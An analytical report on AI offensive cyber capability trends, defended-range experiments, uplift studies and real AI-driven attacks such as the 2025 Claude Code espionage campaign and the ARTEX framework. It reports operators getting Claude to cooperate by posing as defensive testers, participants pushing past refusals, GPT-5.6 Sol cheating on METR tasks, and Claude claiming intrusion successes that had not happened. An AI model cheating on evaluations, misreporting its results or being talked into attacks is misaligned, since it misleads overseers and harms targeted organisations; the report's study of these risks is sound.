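Two grants later funded Peters's move into AI safety research and led to the creation of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit. In 2026, Lyptus repeated his study with better data on how long the tasks take humans, which ten security professionals helped calibrate. It also added two benchmarks based on real software flaws, including CyberGym. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes the main results, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers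 find* gives the token budgets used to obtain them.

AISI used its own suite of narrow tasks. The UK's science and technology department (DSIT) published AISI's eight-month estimate in December 2025 in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026, AISI's internal estimate had fallen to 4.7 months.

| Study | Tasks | Human times | Success rate | Budget per attempt | Latest horizon | Doubling time |
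|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 552, from five benchmarks | Mostly AI-assisted estimates; winning teams' times for 40 tasks | 50% | 15 or 25 actions on capture-the-flag tasks | 6 minutes (best models of mid-2025) | About 5 months since 2019 |
| Lyptus, 2026 | 291, with seven benchmarks | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | 50% | 2 million tokens | 3.2 hours (Opus 4.6), 3.1 hours (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 9.8 months since 2019; 5.7 since 2024 |
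| Lyptus, larger budget | As above | As above | 50% | 10 million tokens | 10.5 hours (GPT-5.3 Codex) | – |
| AISI, November 2025 | Narrow suite | Expert timings and estimates | 50% and 80% | – | – | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Narrow suite | Timings for over a third of tasks; expert estimates for the rest | 80% | 2.5 million tokens | 16 minutes (Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

The horizons in this table aren't directly comparable. Extending Lyptus's trend, which doubles every 5.7 months, back from Opus 4.6's 3.2 hours gives a horizon of a little over an hour for mid-2025, when Peters found six minutes. Part of the gap is probably due to his limit of 25 actions. To finish the 25-hour challenge within that limit, an AI had to achieve as much with each action, on average, as a winning team did in an hour.

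The 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 is an 80% horizon for a model from September 2025, so it isn't directly comparable with Lyptus's three hours. On METR's software tasks, 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons. If that ratio also holds for cyber tasks, Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon was between 64 and 96 minutes. Five more months of growth at AISI's rate would bring it to between 2.2 and 3.3 hours, close to what Lyptus measured for the models of February 2026. This rough check suggests that AISI's and Lyptus's results differ less than they appear to in the table.

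### Where the trend starts

Lyptus got doubling times of 9.8 months and 5.7 months from the same study by starting the trend in different years. According to The Decoder's description of Lyptus's chart, horizons grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours in early 2026, which is between eight and nine doublings. If about four of those came after the start of 2024, the earlier ones took a year or more each. The 9.8-month figure therefore averages a slow period and a fast one, so it doesn't describe either well.

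The slow period also rests on little evidence. Clark lists only three models from before 2024: GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Peters's estimate shows how much those early models can affect the estimated doubling time. His trend also starts with GPT-2, and Lyptus reused all five of his benchmarks, yet his doubling time is half of Lyptus's long-run figure. A steady five-month doubling that ends at six minutes in mid-2025 implies that GPT-2's horizon was about 0.03 seconds, far shorter than any task in his set. Lyptus put it at 30 seconds. The slope of Peters's trend depends heavily on GPT-2, which was too weak for his tasks to measure, even though the fit has an R² of 0.94.

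A later start date is better for estimating the current pace. AISI starts its February trend in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This leaves few models in the data, so one unusually good release could distort the trend. AISI checked for this by leaving out each model in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. However, the check can't detect errors that affect all the models, such as poor estimates of how long people need for the hardest tasks.

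The drop in doubling time from eight months to 4.7 may be partly due to different starting dates. The 4.7-month figure is an average since late 2024, but AISI doesn't give the starting date for its November 2025 estimate of eight months. If horizons had doubled every eight months from late 2024 until November, they would have had to more than triple in the next three months for the average to reach 4.7 months by February. This is possible, since several strong models came out that winter. But if the November trend began before late 2024, the real acceleration was smaller than the two figures suggest.

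### Success rate and token budget

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes every horizon shorter, but it doesn't necessarily change the doubling time. If each model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, both grow at the same rate. AISI's November estimate of the doubling time was eight months at both success rates.

The choice of success rate matters more for predicting when models will reach a particular horizon. If the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, it is two to 2.6 doublings behind. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the best models would go from completing tasks of a given length half the time to completing them 80% of the time in about nine to 12 months. At the eight-month doubling time, that would take 16 to 21 months.

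The token budget can have an even larger effect. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when it had five times as many tokens. At Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months, an increase of that size from new models would take about ten months.

The 10.5-hour figure may overstate the effect of the extra tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, says the figure came from re-running only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. If so, the model got a second attempt at those tasks as well as a larger token budget. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example of a horizon curve, a second attempt at the original budget would raise a 3.1-hour horizon to about 8.6 hours if the attempts were independent. Models tend to get the same result when they repeat a task, so the retry probably helped much less than this, but it could still account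 for some of the increase.

Larger budgets also helped on AISI's ranges, where *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found no plateau.

A low token cap can also hide some of the growth in horizons, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Suppose a model from ten months before GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of one hour with 2 million tokens and 1.5 hours with 10 million. Given GPT-5.3 Codex's actual horizons, the doubling time between the two models would be 6.1 months at the lower budget and 3.6 months at the higher one. Lyptus also thinks its results understate the real rate of progress.

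AISI keeps its cap at 2.5 million tokens partly because models succeed so often without a cap that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

### What a year of growth would mean

Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in horizon within a year or two. The table starts from Lyptus's two results for GPT-5.3 Codex, with the lower one rounded to three hours.

| Doubling time | 3 hours, after one year | 3 hours, after two years | 10.5 hours, after one year |
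|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 months | 7.0 hours | 16 hours | 25 hours |
| 8 months | 8.5 hours | 24 hours | 30 hours |
| 5.7 months | 12.9 hours | 56 hours | 45 hours |
| 4.7 months | 17.6 hours | 103 hours | 62 hours |

After one year, the fastest rate gives a horizon 2.5 times as long as the slowest. The choice of starting horizon matters more, because 10.5 hours is 3.5 times as long as three hours. The token budget is therefore at least as important as the doubling time, and a forecast that omits it is incomplete.

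Such a forecast can be far off. Starting from three hours in February 2026, these rates imply a 20-hour horizon between about March 2027 and spring 2028. But by May 2026, Mythos Preview was already completing The Last Ones, a range that AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours, in most of its attempts. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because AISI allowed far more tokens on the range and one network may be unusually easy for its length. Still, if an organisation had planned its defences around the forecast, they would have been at least ten months too late for this attack.

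Lyptus found that the open-weight model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the best closed models. That equals Lyptus's estimate of the recent doubling time, so GLM-5's horizon should be about half of theirs. AISI later found a gap of four to seven months for newer open-weight models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

### The software trend

METR's original study found that horizons on software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. AISI recalculated the doubling time from METR's 80% horizons for models since late 2024 and got 4.2 months, or four months with Mythos Preview included. That is close to the 4.7 months AISI found for cyber tasks.

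The agreement between the two trends makes it less likely that the fast growth is a quirk of AISI's tasks. But this is weaker evidence than a fully independent result would be, because both trends use many of the same models and the same method of turning scores into horizons.

Horizons seem to be shorter on cyber tasks than on software tasks. METR estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon on software tasks at about 12 hours, nearly four times Lyptus's estimate of its horizon on cyber tasks. But METR's estimate was very uncertain, and Lyptus's 2-million-token budget probably accounts for some of the gap.

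### Why the best models are hard to measure

The longest task in AISI's narrow suite would take an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 almost always pass the suite's longest tasks, even with the token cap. Researchers find a model's horizon from the task length at which its success rate falls, but these models' success rates barely fall on this suite.

Suppose a model gets five attempts at each of six 12-hour tasks and passes all 30. It would have a 74% chance of doing this if its true success rate on such tasks were 99%, and a 21% chance if the rate were 95%. With a slope of 0.6, a 95% success rate at 12 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 73 hours, while 99% implies about 490 hours, and the tester would have no good way to choose between these estimates.

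The slope is also uncertain, because AISI has no tasks long enough to show how quickly the newest models' reliability declines as tasks get longer. The upper error bars for these models on AISI's chart are therefore very large. The lower end of the range is more informative, because a model that keeps passing 12-hour tasks almost certainly has an 80% horizon of at least several hours under those conditions.

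Longer tasks would help, but calibrating them takes a lot of expert time. Timing three experts on one 100-hour task would take 300 hours of skilled work, and some of the experts might fail.

Cheating can also make the best models harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR identified and treated its attempts to cheat. METR detected more cheating from the model than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. If a model cheats mostly on the longest tasks, counting those attempts as successes could greatly exaggerate its horizon, while counting them as failures could leave out tasks it could have solved honestly.

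No newer estimate of the cyber time horizon seems to have appeared by December 2026. AISI has since reported pass rates, steps completed and full completions instead. These are evidence of progress, but they don't directly give a doubling time.

### A single jump or a faster trend

In May 2026, AISI said it was unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break from the previous trend or the start of a faster one. In either case, defenders who had planned around the old rate would have less time than they expected. After a single jump, growth would return to that rate, but with a faster trend, defenders would keep falling further behind.

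Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) offers some support for a single jump. Epoch combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. It estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% interval: three to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). An earlier version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, so the largest jump came from one version of one model. Epoch's index includes results from AISI and Lyptus, so it doesn't independently confirm their findings.

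The next models from the same two developers improved only a little. Epoch describes Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, as modestly better than Mythos Preview, and Irregular found GPT-5.6 Sol slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. These small gains fit a jump followed by ordinary progress, but they are weak evidence that progress had slowed. Only about two months separated each pair of models, and even a 4.7-month doubling time would lengthen horizons by only about a third in that time.

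Progress was also uneven before 2026. In Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the best models' average success rate on the hardest tasks stayed near zero until mid-2025, then rose to about 60% by late autumn. Irregular used different models and agent software at different times, so some of that rise may come from better software. A sudden improvement on one set of tasks also doesn't show that the long-run rate of progress has changed.

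The evidence for a faster trend begins with two February models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, which were above both of Lyptus's trend lines. In April, two developers released models that beat AISI's trend, so the improvement wasn't a breakthrough at a single company. In September, Irregular reported another sharp increase with GPT-6 Astra, and in December two models solved Zero Energy, which AISI had expected to remain unsolved through the year's releases. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as seeing "no evidence" that the acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down.

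These later results make it unlikely that progress jumped once in April and then went back to doubling every eight months, but they don't establish a new rate. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, but a modest increase in ability could explain that if a single difficult step had blocked the weaker model. Steady doubling every four or five months could also look like two jumps five months apart, because developers release only a few leading models a year.

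To tell the two explanations apart, testers would need to give the leading models from late 2024 to December 2026 the same tasks and the same token budgets. Some of the tasks would have to be long enough that the newest models fail them. Testers could then measure how many months ahead of the old trend each model was. That lead would keep growing if the trend had become faster, but would stay about the same after a single jump.

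For example, suppose the old doubling time was 4.7 months and the best model in April was seven months ahead of the trend. If there was only a one-time jump in April, the best model in December would still be about seven months ahead, but if the doubling time had fallen to three months, it would be about 11.5 months ahead. Both values lie inside Epoch's interval for Mythos Preview, so testing one more model with similar precision wouldn't show which had happened. Testers would need results from several models released after April, ideally from more than one developer.

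## What separates a test result from a successful attack on a defended organisation?

An attacker who used GPT-6.2 Astra against the real Oxmere would face conditions that Zero Energy left out. The attacker would have to break in from the internet, avoid detection or finish before anyone reacted, deal with real staff and ageing equipment, and obtain the model without its safeguards. Most of these conditions make a real attack harder than the test, but a few make it easier.

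### Twenty attacks on defended networks

An active defender is a person or program that watches a network and acts against intruders during an attack. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) added AI defenders to two simulated networks and ran ten attacks on each. The enterprise network has about 20 machines and belongs to a fictional technology company. The military network has about 15 machines and contains two organisations, a healthcare provider and a government agency, each behind its own firewalls.

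The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five known state-linked hacking groups. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model made by Alias Robotics, the Spanish company where most of the researchers work. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare, and then the attacker had about five and a half hours.

| Network | Defender | Machines lost in each of five runs | Average |
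|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 | 4.6 |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 6, 10, 10, 11, 12 | 9.8 |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0.4 |

Balassone and colleagues count all ten enterprise runs as successful attacks and none of the military ones. Under their rules, an attacker succeeds by taking at least three machines or the central system of accounts, and a defender succeeds by losing no more than one machine. Two runs ended with two machines lost, which fits neither rule, and the researchers counted one as a success for the attacker and the other as a success for the defender. The results are therefore slightly less clear-cut than the researchers' count, but the difference between the networks is still very large.

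### Why the two networks gave opposite results

Balassone and colleagues credit the military network's internal barriers, which kept attackers in its outer zone, and the defenders' password changes before the attack. They give little credit to live detection, and their data supports this. One defender noticed an enterprise attack after eight minutes but still lost every machine, while the defender in one military run lost nothing despite never noticing the attacker.

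The evidence on passwords is fairly good because it includes comparisons within one network. When Opus 4.6 defended the enterprise network, changed passwords blocked the attackers' progress in two runs, and they took only two machines in one and three in the other. In eight of the ten enterprise runs, the attackers used unchanged preset passwords to take over the defender's management software.

The evidence on internal barriers is weaker because no network was tested both with and without them. The military network was also much harder to take over even without a defender. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had already tested Opus 4.6 against both undefended networks. It took over the enterprise network in about four hours but needed about 48 hours, over several sessions, for the military one. In its first session on the military network, which lasted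 just over four hours, it compromised three machines, all firewalls.

With only five and a half hours, the attacker would probably have failed to take over the military network even if nobody had defended it. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time wouldn't have helped, because the attackers were repeating the same scans well before the end. But in the earlier study, Opus 4.6 also made no headway in a ten-hour session, and it eventually cracked a shared administrator password that gave it access to six more machines. Changing that password in advance would have closed the route. The most likely explanation for the different results is a harder network combined with a short time limit. Changed passwords helped, and live detection seems to have added little.

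### The same network with and without a defender

The earlier study is better evidence of what a defender contributes because it compares attacks on the same networks. It also used two simpler networks, where the attacker had an hour to collect hidden strings.

| Network | No defender | With an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 strings | 4 of 6 with one machine guarded; none with all guarded |
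| 30 machines | 20 of 30 strings | 18 to 21 of 30 with one machine guarded; none with all guarded |
| Enterprise | 11 machines in 4.2 hours | Opus 4.6: 6 machines in 12.2 hours; alias2-mini: 11 machines in 4.8 hours |
| Military | 16 machines in about 48 hours | Opus 4.6: none in 6.9 hours; alias2-mini: none in 4.7 hours |

The complete defences on the 30-machine network are less decisive than they look, because the defenders achieved them by making every server unreachable. The score counted only the strings the attacker captured, so defenders lost no points for taking the whole company offline. Oxmere can't defend its supplier website this way, because its suppliers need to use it.

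On the enterprise network, the Opus 4.6 defender nearly tripled the time the attacker needed but didn't stop the attack. It changed the main passwords but left a default password on the monitoring system, where the attacker found records of the new passwords. Human defenders make mistakes like this too, and one run per defender is too few to tell how often an AI would make them.

The defenders had advantages that a real security team often lacks: a full map of the network, administrator access to every machine, and a 30-minute head start. A real intruder may already be inside when the team starts looking.

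However, the attacker, Opus 4.6, was a weaker model than the ones that solved Zero Energy. It didn't complete The Last Ones in any of AISI's ten attempts, so its failures are weak evidence of how the Astra models would perform against the same defenders. AI systems have also made some progress against automated defences. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of openly available ranges, they altered their attack code to get past protection on individual machines.

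### Escaping notice or outrunning the response

In April, AISI was planning ranges with real-time incident response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. But neither people nor AI responded to alarms on Zero Energy, as Help Net Security notes, which makes the test easier than an attack on a company with a capable security team.

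How much easier an attack is without defenders depends on how often they would notice the attacker's actions. Suppose an attack takes 1,000 actions, and the security team evicts the intruder as soon as it notices one. If each action has an independent 0.1% chance of being noticed, the attack has a 37% chance of finishing unnoticed. If each action has a 0.5% chance of being noticed, the attack's chance of finishing unnoticed is below 1%.

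The attackers in the 20 defended runs made little effort to hide. Some guessed passwords tens of thousands of times, which sets off alarms on almost any monitored network, and Balassone and colleagues saw none of the usual evasion methods. Taking over the defender's management software did hide some attackers, because their commands looked like ordinary administration. GPT-6 Astra passed only about half of Irregular's evasion tests, so stealth may be a real weakness of newer models as well. But when a test range doesn't penalise conspicuous attacks, they don't show that a model is unable to avoid detection.

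An attacker can partly make up for poor stealth with speed. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a team that always found and removed the intruder within five hours would have stopped all 12 runs. Five hours would have been too slow in one of the enterprise runs, where Opus 4.6 took over the central accounts in 84 minutes.

A company's response may be slow even when its alarms work well. According to *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper proposing an AI defence system, companies have automated detection and scripted responses, but people still make the higher-level decisions. If Oxmere's monitoring software flags the web server at two in the morning, someone has to decide whether to disconnect it and lose the night's orders.

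### Getting in from outside

The Last Ones and Zero Energy both left out the break-in. This makes a test easier, but how much easier depends on the target.

The 20 defended runs did start from outside. On the enterprise network, attackers got in through firewalls that still had default passwords, but on the military network, most never left the outer zone. One attacker found working passwords there, but a firewall kept it from using them.

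Stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra can exploit zero-days, which gives them more ways to break in, but a zero-day helps with this only if the target runs the vulnerable software where an outsider can reach it. Mathur reports that AISI counts initial access among the barriers that remain between its test and a real attack. AISI plans a test that starts outside the network, which should show how large this barrier is for the newest models, at least on one network.

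### Real users and untidy systems

The lack of real staff probably makes ranges harder to attack than real organisations. In one of the military runs, the attacker emailed malicious messages to the organisation and got no response, because the range had no employees to open them. At Oxmere, 300 people read email every day, and one careless click could give an attacker the foothold that the model failed to get on the range.

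Staff can also hinder an attacker by changing passwords, switching off computers and reporting odd behaviour. But people are one of the most common sources of weakness in a network, so a test range without them is probably harder to attack than one with them.

Old and forgotten equipment often helps attackers, but it can also hinder them. A model that handles modern systems well may do poorly with an undocumented 20-year-old program.

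Some evidence about real systems comes from AISI, which spent two weeks using several leading models to look for setup mistakes in a staging copy of its own research platform, which had defences. The models helped AISI's staff find several real problems. One was an unplanted, previously unknown mistake in the cloud setup that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. But AISI's engineers knew the system and worked alongside the models, so this doesn't show that a model could have found the mistake from outside, or used it without setting off an alarm.

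### Safeguards on public models

AISI switched off the Astra models' cyber safeguards, which makes its test easier than an attack by an ordinary customer would be. AISI also used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra about a week before OpenAI launched the model, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

Safeguards have to block attackers without blocking defenders, who often ask for the same things. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates. OpenAI responded in August with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer requests and is open only to defenders the company has vetted. This lets OpenAI keep the public version strict, but it also gives attackers more reason to steal an approved defender's account.

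An attacker can avoid a developer's safeguards by using an open-weight model, if one is capable enough. On The Last Ones, open-weight models were about seven months behind the best closed ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. If the same gap held for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, an open-weight equivalent would appear around April 2027. That date is very uncertain. AISI warns that its comparison doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

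### What AI adds to a person's ability

Safeguards and autonomous tests both concern what a model will do. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much a model helps a person, measured as the person's success rate with AI minus their success rate without it.

Suppose an agent working alone would succeed in 30% of attacks on companies like Oxmere. A novice who could never succeed alone gains 30 percentage points just by starting the agent. An expert who already succeeds 60% of the time might gain ten points, or none, so a model with a lot of autonomous ability can provide very little uplift to someone who is already better. An older chatbot that couldn't finish any attack alone might still provide uplift to the expert by explaining an error message.

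AISI commissioned RAND, a US research organisation, to measure how much AI models help people without expert hacking skills. The study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 157 participants to work with or without AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The challenges formed three complete attack chains, covering network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. Participants had eight hours, and those given models used them as chatbots.

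On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast.

Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful amount of help. If half of the participants were novices, there were about 39 in each group. With completion rates of around 40%, the margin of error would be over 20 percentage points either way, which is larger than the observed difference of 18 points.

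Refusals hindered participants but generally didn't stop them. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, so the chatbots may have helped them mainly by getting them started.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up that gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that runs Anthropic's models as agents, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge and intervened only when a process hung. The safeguards on these publicly sold models didn't prevent any of the solutions, but a training exercise may be less likely to trigger them than an attack on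 Oxmere.

This is a striking change from a trial in which people with chatbots almost never finished the harder chains. But Sperisen and colleagues ran the agents themselves instead of repeating the trial, so they are inferring that novices could do the same. One model also used progress that a different model had left behind on a target, so at least one solution was easier than it should have been. The follow-up changed both the models and the way they worked, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from each.

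People may not get the full benefit of an agent, or they may improve on what it can do alone. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes teams that planned to work alongside an AI assistant but handed it whole tasks once they were under time pressure. Whether this helped depended strongly on their expertise, partly because experts wrote more detailed requests. A strong agent's autonomous ability is probably a good guide to how much it would help a novice, but it may underestimate how much the agent would help a skilled attacker, who can correct it and take over where it fails.

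### Do the tests overstate or understate the danger?

In May, AISI repeated its warning that its results don't show how models would perform against defended company systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The experiments with active defenders give this warning some support, because good preparation sometimes stopped the attacker completely. Reading Zero Energy's perfect scores as the odds of a break-in at a bank with a round-the-clock security team would overstate the danger.

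Tests can also understate what an attacker could do, because they use fixed budgets and simple agent software. This is partly why AISI calls its results a floor. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an experiment in which adversaries improved an agent's capability by more than 40% within a fixed computing budget. For their runs with defences in place, they chose a team of cooperating agents because it had done better than the alternatives.

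Attackers also don't need to succeed against any particular company, so a success rate that would reassure one company can still be enough for a criminal. If an agent had a 2% chance against each defended target, an attacker who tried 100 of them would have an 87% chance of getting into at least one, assuming the attempts were independent. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, the 100 attempts would come to about $17,000.

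In the NCSC's December assessment of the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh says that AISI's results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The NCSC still warns that some UK businesses' networks could be compromised, and advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, according to Engadget.

The new advice applies to every organisation now, which makes it more urgent than the NCSC's earlier threat assessment. In that assessment, the NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences failed to keep up.

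Haigh's recommendations, which he acknowledges are not new, cover several of the conditions missing from Zero Energy. He wants organisations to take services off the internet if they don't need to be there, which makes the break-in harder, and to watch continuously for intruders. He also wants them to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to disconnect old systems they can't patch or monitor. Finally, he wants them to be able to isolate and restore a compromised system while essential services keep running, which the AI defenders on the 30-machine network failed to do.

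Haigh's position is reasonable, because the objection that tests lack defenders applies only to organisations that have them. Oxmere, with 300 staff, may have nobody watching its network at night. If GPT-6.2 Astra took its median time of 15.4 hours there, an attack that began at 6 pm on a Friday would finish at about 9:30 am on Saturday, two days before the IT staff returned.

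## What have real AI-driven attacks achieved?

Attackers have used AI agents to break into banks, government agencies and technology companies. In the best-documented cases, a person set the goal and agents did most of the work, usually by exploiting weaknesses that a human could also have exploited. Many attempts failed, and in one campaign agents found more than 200 security problems but earned their operator nothing. AI models under test also reached real organisations' systems in 2026, as SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (2026) reports, although no attacker had sent them there.

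### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group was sponsored by the Chinese state and targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

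The human operators chose the targets and got Claude to cooperate by pretending the work was defensive testing. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected credentials, moved between machines and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The operators approved the important steps, such as starting to exploit a target, using stolen credentials to reach more machines, and choosing which data to take. Anthropic estimated that each campaign needed perhaps four to six such decisions, according to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025).

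Anthropic also estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the volume, speed and pattern of its activity. It's not clear what that percentage measures. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent 1–4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent 2–10 minutes on review and approval. In another, Claude worked on a database for 2–6 hours and a person for 5–20 minutes. People accounted for only about 3–5% of the working time in these examples, but the attack couldn't continue without their approval, so that share understates their contribution.

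Claude also reported successes that hadn't happened. Some credentials it claimed to have didn't work, and it presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside researchers doubted the campaign was as significant as Anthropic suggested. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, didn't believe attackers could get such reliable work from models that frustrated everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Ars Technica asked how useful the automation was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether more conventional methods would have worked better. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China doesn't support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented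 automated attacks*.

Tentler's objection is weaker now that agents have completed whole attacks in AISI's tests, although those agents used newer models. Beaumont was right that the tools were mostly standard and openly available, but Anthropic's main claim was about how little human labour the campaign needed. The question about conventional methods can't be answered, because nobody knows how many of the same 30 organisations a human team would have breached. The 80–90% estimate depends on Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic published too little technical detail for outsiders to check it.

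### From one state group to many attackers

In the next major case, a single operator compromised nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, according to Express Computer's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* (2026). The operator reached tax records, patient files and electoral infrastructure. AI systems ran more than 5,000 commands, with one system working on the intrusions and another processing the stolen data. Investigators learned this from material they recovered from the attacker's servers, which is better evidence than an estimate based on the speed of the attack.

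Other attackers were trying agents too. In June, testimony to the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described a suspected Chinese actor using agents against Asian technology firms. Google investigated an attacker who used an AI coding tool to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. But Google said in September that it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

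### The spread of ARTEX

By then, attackers no longer had to build their own software for directing agents. An agentic offensive framework directs the agents once the attackers have set a goal. The best-known one, ARTEX, was meant for authorised security testing. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in July 2026. The Wall Street Journal has identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese engineer, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026).

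The FBI says attackers had begun using ARTEX by August 2026. On 8 October, the developer withdrew the code and denied any involvement in the attacks, but people had already copied it more than 12,000 times. In November, the security company Infrawatch counted over 130 variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026).

ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so operators connect it to one. The FBI found that attackers mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which are capable and cheap and rarely refuse requests presented as security testing. These details come from the FBI's 13 November alert, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026).

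Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465 ARTEX installations with control panels visible online. About 650 were in two blocks of identical machines, which leaves roughly 815 that look distinct, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026). Some may belong to legitimate testers, as a Censys researcher points out in UA.News' *More than 800 exposed systems with Artex tool found online*. Other installations are behind firewalls, where Censys can't see them. The count therefore shows that ARTEX is widely available, but it isn't a reliable measure of how many attackers use it.

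Attackers also use similar frameworks, including Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* reports that Google saw attackers use Cairn against organisations including US aerospace companies, and a modified PentAGI to scan organisations across Asia.

### Who the attackers hit

In South Korea, an attacker used ARTEX and Claude Code to attack Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana banks and exposed personal data on about 67,000 people, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). The attacker got into one bank through a loan inquiry service for brokers and another through a mobile system for employees, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026). Neither was a main banking system. In a separate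 case, South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The gang stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.

The case of ConnectWise, a US software company, involved far more targets. In October, attackers stole credentials belonging to its cloud backup service and used them to try to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. Some press reports, including *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026), say the attackers gained access to that many customers. But Microsoft, which investigated, reported only attempts, and said a successful sign-in doesn't necessarily mean that anyone accessed or stole customer data (The Vanguard USA, *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*, 2026).

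The confirmed number is much smaller. Huntress, a security firm, confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 customers by 16 October. A day later, it had seen the attackers try to sign in at almost 1,000 customers, with more than 300 successes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*.

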